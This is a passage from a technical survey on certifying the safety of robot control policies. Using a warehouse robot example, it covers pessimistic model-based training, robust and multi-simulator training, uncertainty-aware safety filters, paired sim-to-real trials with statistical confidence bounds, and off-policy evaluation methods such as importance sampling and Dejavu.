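The real cost return of every policy is at most its simulated cost return under c̃. This bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds after training or after choosing the best of 100 candidates. For the warehouse robot the penalty is 99u, so a move with an uncertainty of 0.01 adds almost as much cost as a move in contact with a shelf. A policy with a simulated contact cost of 4 meets the limit of 5 only if u averages about 0.0001 or less over its visits.

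The penalty may keep the policy away from good routes where the model is uncertain. The trained policy's return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's total penalty. The penalty counts once because training subtracts it from the other policy's return, and again because the model may underestimate that return.

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, apply pessimism to policies trained on recorded data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step. MOReL moves the policy permanently into a state with a large negative reward whenever the model's error exceeds a threshold. For the warehouse robot, this would mean the full penalty of 100 for permanent contact. Lu, Ball and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that neither method can calculate the error its theory requires, because that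 would take knowledge of the real environment.

In practice, both methods train an *ensemble*, several neural networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random values. MOReL bases its penalty on the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, while MOPO uses the largest amount of noise that any network predicts. In *MOPO*'s experiments, both kinds of penalty led to much better policies than no penalty. These results support pessimism as a training method, but the bound on real performance holds only if the substitute penalty is at least as large as the true error requires.

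The weight λ also needs to be set carefully, because the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task (*UNIQ*, 2026). *UNIQ* adjusts for this with conformal calibration. It subtracts its penalty from the estimated value of an action and uses no environment model, so model errors cannot add to errors in the value estimate.

### Training over a set of models

*Robust optimisation* replaces the single model with a set of models and requires the policy to meet the limit in each one. If the real environment belongs to the set, a policy's real cost is at most its highest cost across the models. This bound holds for every policy at once, so it still holds for the policy that optimisation selects. The guarantee does not apply if the real environment lies outside the set.

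Domain randomisation is usually less strict than robust training, because it limits only the average cost return over the set. Suppose a policy has a cost return of 2 on four simulated floors and 12 on a fifth. The average is 4, which meets the limit, but the real floor may resemble the fifth. Robust training would reject this policy. Neither method would reveal a danger that is missing from all five floors, such as a pallet that shifts when the robot touches it.

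As and colleagues give an example in which domain randomisation fails even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. An agent chooses once between actions A and B, then stays permanently in either a harmful state that earns reward or a harmless state that earns none. With an error of one percentage point, the probabilities are as follows.

| Action | Chance of the harmful state in every simulator | Real chance |
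|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 51% |

If the limit permits a 51% chance of harm, A meets it in every simulator and earns more reward than B. Training therefore selects A, although only B meets the limit in reality.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost before averaging over the simulators. The theorem bases this penalty on the largest Wasserstein distance between any simulator and the real environment, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant for the real continuation cost. Any policy that meets the cost limit with this penalty included also meets it in the real environment. The printed penalty has one more factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the proof needs, so it is stricter than necessary but still safe.

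Both the distance and the constant are unknown without real data, so SPiDR estimates the penalty. At each step, it samples the next state from several variants of the simulator, adds up the variances of the state's coordinates, and multiplies the total by λ. If the mismatch is bounded, As and colleagues prove that a suitable λ makes this an upper bound on the required penalty. But that λ also depends on how far the simulators are from reality.

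SPiDR met the limit in the race-car and Unitree Go1 trials described earlier. On the Go1, it completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, a robust training method run with its default settings, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues also tested six tasks using a second simulator in place of reality. In the race-car task, the training simulator could not reproduce some effects in the test simulator, and only SPiDR met the limit among the methods they tested. This shows that the estimated penalty can help when reality lies outside the set, but not how far outside the set reality can be before the penalty stops helping.

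### Several simulators instead of one

Varying the friction or mass in one simulator leaves its basic equations unchanged. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore train a humanoid robot's policy in several physics simulators at once. In a theorem, they claim that the worst-case reward gap across policies is no larger for a mixture of simulators than for the best single simulator. Their proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any single simulator, and it uses the mixture with the best possible weights.

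That assumption is stronger than it sounds. Suppose a real robot slides 20 cm when it brakes, while one simulator predicts 10 cm and another 30 cm. An equal mixture predicts 10 cm half the time and 30 cm the other half, so its Wasserstein distance from reality is 10 cm, the same as for each simulator alone. When outcomes are deterministic, a mixture cannot be more accurate than the best simulator in any one situation. It can have a smaller worst-case error only if different simulators are wrong in different situations.

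The weights matter, because an equal mixture of a perfect simulator and a wrong one is worse than the perfect one alone. Nobody knows the best weights without real data. The theorem also describes a mixture that chooses a simulator at random at every step, whereas PolySim runs each training episode in a single simulator.

Lei and colleagues trained policies to imitate 14 human movements and tested them in MuJoCo, a simulator none of the policies had trained in. An attempt failed if the robot's average body position was ever more than 0.5 m from the target.

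| Training simulators | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 52.8 percentage points compares training in all three simulators with training in IsaacSim alone, the weakest of the three. Compared with training in IsaacGym alone, the improvement is 6.4 points. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse than training in Genesis alone, so adding a simulator does not always help. Lei and colleagues report successful runs on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they give no success rates, and those policies had also trained with randomised physical settings.

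### Short rollouts from real states

The short simulated runs from real states discussed earlier also limit how much a policy can exploit the simulator's errors. A warehouse robot that makes fifty decisions a second and moves at 1 metre a second covers only 10 cm in five steps, so it cannot get far into states that the simulator predicts poorly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes WoVR, a method that starts its simulated runs from selected frames of recorded episodes for this reason.

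A short run needs an estimate of everything that happens after it ends. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, get this estimate from a physics simulator and combine it with rewards over H steps of real dynamics:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴV_sim(sᴴ).

In one version of the method, a model learned from real data predicts the H steps, branching from states in real runs. The physics simulator supplies only V_sim, a rough estimate of which states are worth reaching. This version worked on five real manipulation tasks, including hammering, where policies transferred directly from simulation had failed. It needed up to ten times less real data than other fine-tuning methods. The robot still had to learn by acting in the real environment, so this method cannot provide evidence of safety before the first deployment.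 If V_sim overrates a state, the policy can also exploit that error by heading there, however short the run.

Lu and colleagues found that longer runs in the model, combined with larger penalties, usually improved performance in their tests. Prediction errors often came in sudden spikes, after which the model's predictions could become accurate again. Using 20 steps on every task, with a penalty based on the ensemble's standard deviation, raised the average score by 43% over MOPO, which used at most five steps.

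### Filters that treat unfamiliar states as unsafe

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) simulates the policy's next steps in a learned world model. If the estimated probability of a safety violation is too high, a backup policy takes over. A separate network estimates the danger beyond the end of each simulated run, because errors would accumulate in longer runs. On a small set of Atari games, the method substantially reduced violations during training.

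This kind of filter can fail in the same way as a policy trained in the model. In the car example, the filter would allow the car into the zone because the model predicts the car will reappear somewhere safe. To address this, Seo and colleagues treat a move as a failure if the world model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. They then train the filter's backup policy to avoid both known failures and these uncertain moves.

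The uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble of networks that predict the next *latent state*, the world model's compressed description of the scene. It subtracts the noise that each network predicts, leaving the differences between the networks' predictions. Without this subtraction, the filter would also avoid situations that are familiar but random.

Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold using whole recorded runs. For a new run from the same source, it limits the probability that the filter flags too many familiar moves as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how often the filter accepts an unfamiliar and dangerous move, because the calibration data contain no labelled examples of such moves.

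Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of three without toppling the top one. They used 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and differences between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

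Including uncertain moves prevented about a third of the remaining failures, but one attempt in five still failed. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar moves, not the safety of the whole system. A filter also changes which actions the robot takes, and therefore which states it visits. The warehouse engineers would therefore have to validate the simulator for the policy and filter together.

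### When every model makes the same mistake

MOReL, SPiDR and the uncertainty-aware filter all infer a model's error from differences between models. This fails when the models are wrong in the same way. Suppose five networks learned to predict braking from logs recorded in a dry warehouse. On a wet floor, they all predict a stopping point about 9 cm short of the real one. Their predictions differ from one another by only about 1 cm, so their disagreement greatly understates the error. Adding more networks would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would not reveal the shared 9 cm error.

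In the two-action example by As and colleagues, all the simulators are identical, so their predicted probabilities are the same. SPiDR's sampled next states still vary by chance. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, the expected variance is 0.2499 for the unsafe action A and 0.2500 for the safe action B, so the estimated penalty is slightly larger for the safe action.

Lu and colleagues measured how well ensemble disagreement tracks true error, treating the MuJoCo simulator as the real environment. In one test, they trained ensembles on data from one policy and measured the ensembles' errors on data from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and chose the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then repeated those policies' simulated moves in MuJoCo and compared the outcomes. The table gives the rank correlation between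 the ensemble's standard deviation and its true error, where 1 means that the moves rank in the same order on both measures.

| Simulated robot | Data from other policies | Policies that exploit the model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Hopper | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, ensemble disagreement became a much poorer guide to model error under the policies it is supposed to catch, while on Hopper it worked as well as before. *UNIQ* calls disagreement a reliable proxy for uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, but the HalfCheetah result shows that its reliability can depend on how the policy reached those regions. The test may also understate the problem, because these policies were trained without a disagreement penalty. Training with one rewards a policy for exploiting errors that the networks share, since those errors raise its score without raising the penalty.

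Lu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could identify the largest 1% of errors. Disagreement, measured by standard deviation, was higher for a randomly chosen large error than for a randomly chosen smaller one about 93% of the time. This ranking is useful for training, but a bound needs a penalty that is large enough at nearly every step, which a correct ranking does not ensure.

Suppose the warehouse robot's penalty is too small on a share f of the policy's simulated visits. The real cost can then exceed the penalised cost by up to 9,900 × f, so f must be about 0.0001 or less to keep the excess below 1. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers would have to put the real robot into about 30,000 states sampled independently from the simulated runs and find no case where the penalty was too small. This assumes that the robot's moves are predictable enough for a single outcome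 to reveal the error. The test of continuation costs in the previous section can need far fewer moves, but it requires real runs of the trained policy.

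## Running the same policy in the model and in reality

Once the engineers are willing to run the trained policy in the warehouse, they can measure its cost gap directly by running it in both the simulator and the warehouse and comparing the cost returns. This comparison measures only the total effect of the simulator's errors on the cost, whichever predictions are wrong, so the engineers need no coverage ratio or Lipschitz constant.

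### Paired trials

The engineers draw a task at random from the tasks that the robot will face in use. A task specifies the delivery, the robot's starting point and the positions of pallets and people. They run the policy on this task in the warehouse and record the cost return Y. They then set up the same task in the simulator, run the same policy and record the cost return X. The difference D = Y − X is the result of one *paired trial*, and the average difference over many trials estimates the cost gap.

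In principle an episode never ends, but the engineers can stop each run after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, because all later steps combined can add at most 0.004 to the cost return. If a supervisor stops the robot earlier to prevent a collision, the cost of the rest of the run is unknown. To be cautious, the engineers can count every later step as contact.

The two results within a pair should resemble each other, but separate pairs must be independent. Trials from one afternoon share the same floor, lighting and battery, so they provide less information than trials from different days. If the engineers run 70 trials in batches of ten, and any two differences from the same batch have a correlation of 0.3, the 70 trials provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

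### From 60,000 trials to 68

Suppose the measured average difference is exactly zero, and the engineers want to show with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 1. The number of trials they need depends on what they assume about the differences. In the table, the observed differences have a standard deviation of 5.

| Method | Assumption, besides independent trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
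| Hoeffding's inequality | Differences lie between −100 and 100 | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | The same | 2,400 |
| Betting method | The same | 350 |
| Normal approximation | The average follows a bell curve of known width | 68 |

Hoeffding's inequality does not use the observed spread, so it has to cover the worst case, in which about half the differences are 100 and half are −100. With a range of 200, it requires 200² × ln(20)/2 trials, or about 60,000. The normal approximation relies entirely on the observed spread and requires (1.645 × 5)² trials, or about 68.

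*Variance-adaptive* bounds fall between these two. They use the observed spread but remain valid for every distribution within the range. The empirical Bernstein bound adds

√(2v × ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R × ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

to the observed average, where v is the observed variance, R is the range and δ is the permitted error probability, here 5%. The second term allows for extreme values that have not yet appeared. For the robot, it accounts for most of the 2,400 trials.

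A newer method, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, treats the problem as a series of bets. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test robot arms. To test a candidate value m for the true gap, the engineers track an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets before each trial that the difference will be below m. The gambler wins or loses in proportion to how far the difference is from m. If m is the true gap, the game is fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The engineers can therefore rule out any value of m for which the gambler reaches 20. For the robot, this rules out every gap above 1 after about 350 trials. The 5% covers the whole sequence of bets, so the engineers may check the result after every trial and stop early. With the other three methods,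 they have to fix the number of trials in advance.

No method that is valid for all distributions in the range could work with far fewer than 350 trials. A gap of 1 can come entirely from a 1% chance that the real robot gets stuck against a shelf at the start of a run, while the simulated robot never does. The chance of missing this event in 68 trials is 50%, and if it is missed, the remaining differences would look harmless. The engineers should use the normal approximation only if they have some other reason to rule out such events.

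### Failures too rare to observe

Some safety limits cap the probability of a failure, such as knocking a person over. If this probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. As in the audit of the learned cost, about 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. In general, if N trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N.

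A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million trials without a failure. At 20 seconds each, that is nearly two years of non-stop driving. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trials. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives thresholds for large-scale deployment of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Direct testing against these thresholds would take 30,000 items without a failure for the robots and about 340,000 years of flying without a failure for the aircraft.

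A simulator can produce millions of runs, but He et al. warn that it may underestimate the failure rate because both the robot and its surroundings differ from their simulated versions. Paired trials do not solve this problem. To support a failure-rate limit of one in a million, the engineers would have to show that the simulated and real rates differ by less than one in a million, which takes about as many real trials as measuring the real rate directly.

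### Bounds from the largest observed difference

The same formula can bound a prediction error. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and measured how far it ended up from where a simple model of a wheeled vehicle predicted. They repeated this N times and took the largest error as their estimate of the sim-to-real gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new error from the same distribution stays within this estimate with probability at least 1 − ε. For the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, 600 samples gave a probability of 99.5% at 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97% at the same confidence.

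Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step. For each robot, they tried at least ten controllers until they found one with at least a 99% chance, at 95% confidence, of reaching its goal without a crash in this harsher simulator. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. These runs alone show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%.

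The 99% applies to the simulator with disturbances but not to the hardware, because the gap covers only a single step. If each real step has a 0.5% chance of an error larger than the gap, and the errors are independent, a run of 200 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The simulated disturbances also point in random directions and partly cancel, whereas a real robot may drift the same way at every step. The theorems do not establish what Akella and colleagues claim in the abstract, that their method produces controllers with an arbitrarily high probability of behaving safely on hardware. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that controllers that do well in this simulator are likely to do well on hardware.

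In an earlier experiment, described in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) ran the same walking controller on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, and in its simulator. They scored each run as a whole, and the score was positive if the robot reached the commanded speed without overshooting too far and then held it. They searched for the commanded speed at which the real and simulated scores differed most on average, using *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next test. By the margin argument, applied to every commanded speed at once, the lowest simulated score minus the largest average difference is a lower bound on the lowest real score.

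The lowest simulated score was 0.014, so the controller narrowly passed in simulation. The largest average difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees. The laboratory bound was therefore 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, which could not rule out a failure. The real robot did fail in the laboratory, scoring −0.045 at its highest forward speed. Akella and colleagues suspect that the motors lost power as the battery drained.

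They set the error probability of these bounds at one in a million. That figure depends on the assumption that the difference varies smoothly with speed, within a limit the researchers chose. The method also compares separate random runs and averages the absolute differences, so even a perfect simulator would show a gap if the robot's behaviour varied from run to run.

### Using many simulated runs to sharpen a few real ones

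The engineers already know that the simulated cost return is 4, so showing that the gap is at most 1 is the same as showing that the real cost return is at most 5. They could do this with real runs alone, which is the better choice with Hoeffding's inequality because real cost returns lie between 0 and 100, half the range of the paired differences. About 15,000 real runs are enough if their average is 4. Pairing helps only when the bound depends on the spread of the data and the simulated returns distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

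Suppose the robot's average cost return over 50 real trials is 5.0. On the same 50 tasks, the simulated average is 4.6, although the simulator's average over all tasks is 4.0. By chance, the engineers seem to have drawn harder tasks than usual. The method of *control variates* corrects for this:

estimated real cost = 5.0 − β × (4.6 − 4.0),

where β sets how much of the simulated difference to subtract. With β = 1, the estimate is 4.4.

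Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β and the resulting variance. With n paired trials and k extra simulated runs on other tasks, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of Y)/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired trials. With unlimited simulated runs, the last factor becomes 1 − ρ². For ρ = 0.8 it is 0.36, so 50 real trials give the same standard error as about 139 would without a simulator. With only 200 extra simulated runs, they are worth about 102. If the real cost returns have a standard deviation of 5, the 50 trials alone give a one-sided margin of error of 1.16 under the normal approximation. Unlimited simulated runs reduce it to 0.70.

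This works even if the simulator is inaccurate. If it overstated every cost by 10, the two simulated averages would be 14.6 and 14.0, and the correction would be the same. If it predicted a cost of zero for every task, both averages would be zero and the estimate would stay at 5.0. A bad simulator gives a wider confidence interval than a good one, but it does not bias the estimate for any β fixed in advance. Choosing β from the same trials introduces a small bias, which *Sim2Val* and *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) both treat as negligible in large samples. Choosing β from separate data would remove this bias.

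If real and simulated results are uncorrelated, the best β is zero, so the simulator doesn't make the estimate worse. Fixing β at 1 would add noise to the estimate in that case. When real and simulated results have the same variance, β = 1 improves the estimate if their correlation is above 0.5 and makes it worse if the correlation is below that.

Luo and colleagues tested the method by estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections in recorded drives, which a simulator had reconstructed from the vehicles' logs. The correlation was 0.995. An estimate from 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

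On a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 paired trials to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials could now replace 200 real ones, but training the network took another 50, so the saving is about five trials.

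### SureSim: intervals that hold for small samples

*Prediction-powered inference* is a general statistical method that combines a few true measurements with many predictions. Its basic form takes the average of many simulated results and adds the average real-minus-simulated difference from the paired trials, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. SureSim, by Badithela and colleagues, applies the method to robots and computes the confidence interval with the betting method. The interval is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

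They argue that the usual intervals for control variates lack this guarantee because those intervals rely on an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few real trials. In a test that used one simulator setting in place of reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulated runs increased.

The real experiments used a Franka Panda robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For the simulator, software generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The researchers tested two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials, plus up to 700 extra simulated trials for the first policy or about 2,100 for π₀.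 The researchers compared SureSim's 90% confidence intervals with intervals from real trials alone.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

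For the tomato policy, SureSim narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, about 14%. The variances in the table suggest a reduction of about 28% for a large sample with unlimited simulation, so the guarantee for small samples reduced the possible gain by about half.

The failure in the last row matters most for safety. From the three easier positions, π₀'s average real score was 0.983, so it rarely failed, and the simulator did not predict the few failures that occurred. A policy that is nearly ready for deployment will usually fail rarely too. To reduce the number of real trials needed, its simulator would have to predict which few runs will fail.

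The method is also unbiased only if the extra simulated tasks come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from an online repository because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π₀'s simulated score averaged 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on the repository's objects. SureSim's estimate of the real score is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. Some of the difference may be due to chance. But if the repository's objects are harder, they bias the estimate downwards, and a more accurate simulator would not correct this.

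*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) similarly applies prediction-powered inference, using simulated scenes reconstructed from images with 3D Gaussian splatting. It uses the original two-stage version, which computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the paired difference and then adds them. In the SureSim experiments, this version needed many more simulated runs to reach the same interval width.

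### When trials cannot be paired

Pairing requires engineers to copy each real task into the simulator, but sometimes they do not know the objects' exact positions. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, avoid this by training a neural network to predict the real result from information that is easy to collect, such as a photograph of the starting scene. The training data can come from simulators, older policies or other robots. The final estimate is the network's average prediction over many real starting scenes, plus its average error on real trials outside its training data. Adding the average error removes any bias in the predictions, so the old and simulated data can make the estimate less precise but not wrong on average.

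In one experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. The researchers had 100 real attempts and 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy. They also photographed 200 real starting arrangements without running the robot. The variance of the estimated success rate was consistently lower than with the 100 real attempts alone.

The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came in a driving experiment that used a detailed simulation in place of reality. Luo and colleagues had 200 test results for the newest policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. Their method made the estimate from the 200 tests as precise as one from about 325 tests without it. When they moved a policy from the United States to Germany and used the American results to train the network, the variance fell by between 15% and 20%.

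### One policy and one distribution of tasks

As with the audits of the learned cost, retraining the policy requires new trials, although the old ones can still help train an *X4Val*-style predictor. The correlation is also calculated for a single policy, across individual trials. A simulator that correctly ranks different policies by their average scores may still fail to predict which of one policy's runs will go badly.

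The results also apply only to the distribution that the trial tasks came from. Suppose the engineers test by day, when the robot's cost gap is zero, but one shift in five is at night, when the gap is 10. The overall gap is then 2, twice the margin, and no number of daytime trials would reveal it. Luo and colleagues point out that real test data often contain too many interesting or dangerous situations, so the plain average of such data does not estimate the average in normal use. They also note that their method estimates only this average, so it can miss serious failures in a small part of the robot's work.

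Direct tests also require the engineers to run the policy in the warehouse before anyone has shown that it is safe there. Supervisors or padded shelves can reduce the danger, but they change the environment the engineers are trying to measure. Data from an older policy can sometimes replace the first real runs if the engineers make further assumptions.

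## Certifying a new policy before it acts in the real environment

Suppose the warehouse operator will not let the new policy drive until the engineers have shown that it is safe. The old controller has worked in the building for years, with a real cost return of 3, and its logs record what followed each action. Whenever it acted as the new policy would, the logs also contain evidence about the new policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses this evidence to estimate the new policy's real cost without running it.

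### Reweighting recorded episodes

The basic method, *importance sampling*, works only if the old controller chose its actions partly at random. Suppose it passed obstacles on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each, while the new policy goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The engineers give each recorded action the weight

ρ(s, a) = π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s),

so a pass on the left counts 1.2 times and a pass on the right 0.8 times. In the weighted log, the robot goes left 60% of the time, as the new policy would.

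Over several steps the weights multiply. Write ρ₀:ₜ for the product of the weights from step 0 to step t. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Both policies face the same warehouse, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel when we divide one policy's product by the other's. The engineers therefore don't need to know them, and no simulator enters the calculation. *Per-decision importance sampling* gives

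J_C(π_new) = the average over the old controller's episodes of Σₜ γᵗ × ρ₀:ₜ × cₜ,

where cₜ is the recorded cost at step t. The simpler version multiplies every cost by the weights of the whole episode, including actions that came later. Those actions cannot change an earlier collision, so their weights only add noise.

Even the per-decision version is very noisy. In the two-action example, the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. If the robot makes such a choice at every step, the average squared weight after 100 steps is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. To estimate the chance of a rare collision at step 100, the engineers would need roughly 50 recorded episodes for every direct run of the new policy. This robot takes 100 steps in two seconds, so over a 20-second episode the factor grows to about 10¹⁷.

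Discounting helps only if the two policies are very similar. With γ = 0.99, it offsets growth of up to about 2% per step in the average squared weight. In this example, growth stays within that limit only if the new policy's probabilities are between 0.43 and 0.57.

The noise is also lopsided. After 100 steps the median weight is 0.13, while the largest possible weight is about 83 million. Most logs contain none of the rare episodes with huge weights, so most estimates come out too low. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes this tendency towards zero as preferable to overestimation when computing a lower bound on a policy's return, because underestimating a reward is cautious. Underestimating a cost, however, makes a dangerous policy look safe.

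### From an estimate to a guarantee

Each recorded episode gives one weighted cost return, and the engineers can compute a confidence bound from many of these returns. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes bounds designed for their high variance and large range. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of evaluation into a training method. The user sets the lowest acceptable return and an error probability δ, and the algorithm outputs a policy that falls below that return with probability at most δ. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. They demonstrated the method on a 4 × 4 grid, the standard mountain-car problem and real data from digital marketing.

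*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such an algorithm safe if it uses a concentration inequality, and only "semi-safe" if it uses a t-test or the bootstrap, which rely on approximations. Those approximations are especially doubtful here, since the few largest weights may be missing from the sample. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) divides δ equally among multiple safety limits. If the warehouse operator set separate limits for hitting people and hitting shelves, a 5% allowance would be split into 2.5% for each.

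Repeated testing uses up the allowance in the same way. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the error probability over k rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, whereas the original bound stayed at 10% however often a developer updated the policy.

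### Doubly robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. For a single decision, each recorded action gives the estimate

(the model's predicted cost under the new policy) + ρ × (the recorded cost − the model's prediction for the recorded action).

Suppose passing on the left always leads to a cost of 10 and passing on the right to a cost of 2. The new policy's expected cost is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Plain importance sampling gives 12 for each recorded pass on the left and 1.6 for each on the right, which average 6.8 with a standard deviation of 5.2. If a model predicts costs of 9 and 3, the new policy's predicted cost is 6.6. The corrected estimates are 7.8 and 5.8, which still average 6.8 but have a standard deviation of only 1. If the model instead swaps the true costs, predicting 2 for the left and 10 for the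 right, the corrected estimates are 14.8 and −1.2. These also average 6.8 but have a standard deviation of 8, so this model makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

For longer episodes, the estimator applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end. It is called doubly robust because the result is correct on average if either the weights or the model's predictions are right.

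*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested this kind of certification on mountain car, with data from a policy that acted at random. A new policy replaced the random one only if its estimated return, minus a multiple of the standard error, was higher than the random policy's. The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, mainly because policies that differed greatly from the random one could not pass this test under importance sampling. A bound based on the standard error is only approximate, so the experiment is better evidence that the estimator is precise than that it can support a strict guarantee.

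### Dejavu's test

Tangri and Calliess combine simulator training with a strict off-policy test in a method called Dejavu. It trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the policy now in use, the *baseline*. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the two policies close. Dejavu then freezes the candidate and scores it on real episodes of the baseline. For each episode it computes

X = Σₜ γᵗ × min(ρ₀:ₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ,

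which is the per-decision estimate with the cumulative weight capped at ρ_max. Without a cap, X could be arbitrarily large and the confidence bound would not work. In the experiments ρ_max was e, about 2.72, so for the warehouse robot X would lie between 0 and 272.

Capping the weight of each action instead would hide the danger the test is meant to detect. The range of X stays manageable over long episodes only if that cap is below 1/γ, about 1.01. With a cap of 1, the estimated cost can never exceed the baseline's cost on average, however dangerous the candidate is.

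The confidence bound comes from the betting method described for paired trials. Divide X by its largest possible value to get a number Y between 0 and 1. For each possible mean m, the gambler's capital then changes after every episode:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (m − Y)).

The stake λ may depend on earlier episodes but not on the current one, and it must be small enough that the capital never becomes negative. The upper bound on the mean is the largest m for which the capital is below 1/α, where α is the permitted error probability. *Ville's inequality* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the bound holds after every episode simultaneously.

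A test with this guarantee is called *anytime-valid*, because the engineers may stop it at any time.

Dejavu promotes the candidate to baseline if

U + (the most that steps after the end of the recording could cost) ≤ ℓ,

where U is the upper bound converted back to the scale of X. Otherwise it collects more baseline episodes, up to a fixed budget. It also gives up early on candidates that seem unlikely to pass, which may waste a good candidate but cannot make an unsafe one pass.

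The number of episodes the warehouse needs depends on the *slack*, which is how far the new policy's real cost falls below the limit of 5. If the real cost is 4, the slack is 1, and a lower bound by Tangri and Calliess implies that the first test needs at least 2,100 episodes on average, and more if the weighted costs vary a lot. If the real cost were 3, the minimum would be about 1,100. The old controller can record 2,100 episodes in 12 hours of ordinary work, without any new risk.

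A doubly robust statistic would not necessarily save data here. Its correction can be negative, which makes its possible range three times as wide. For the warehouse, the minimum would rise from 2,100 to about 4,300 episodes, even with a perfect cost model. It helps only when the variance, rather than the range, determines how many episodes the test needs.

### One error budget for unlimited updates

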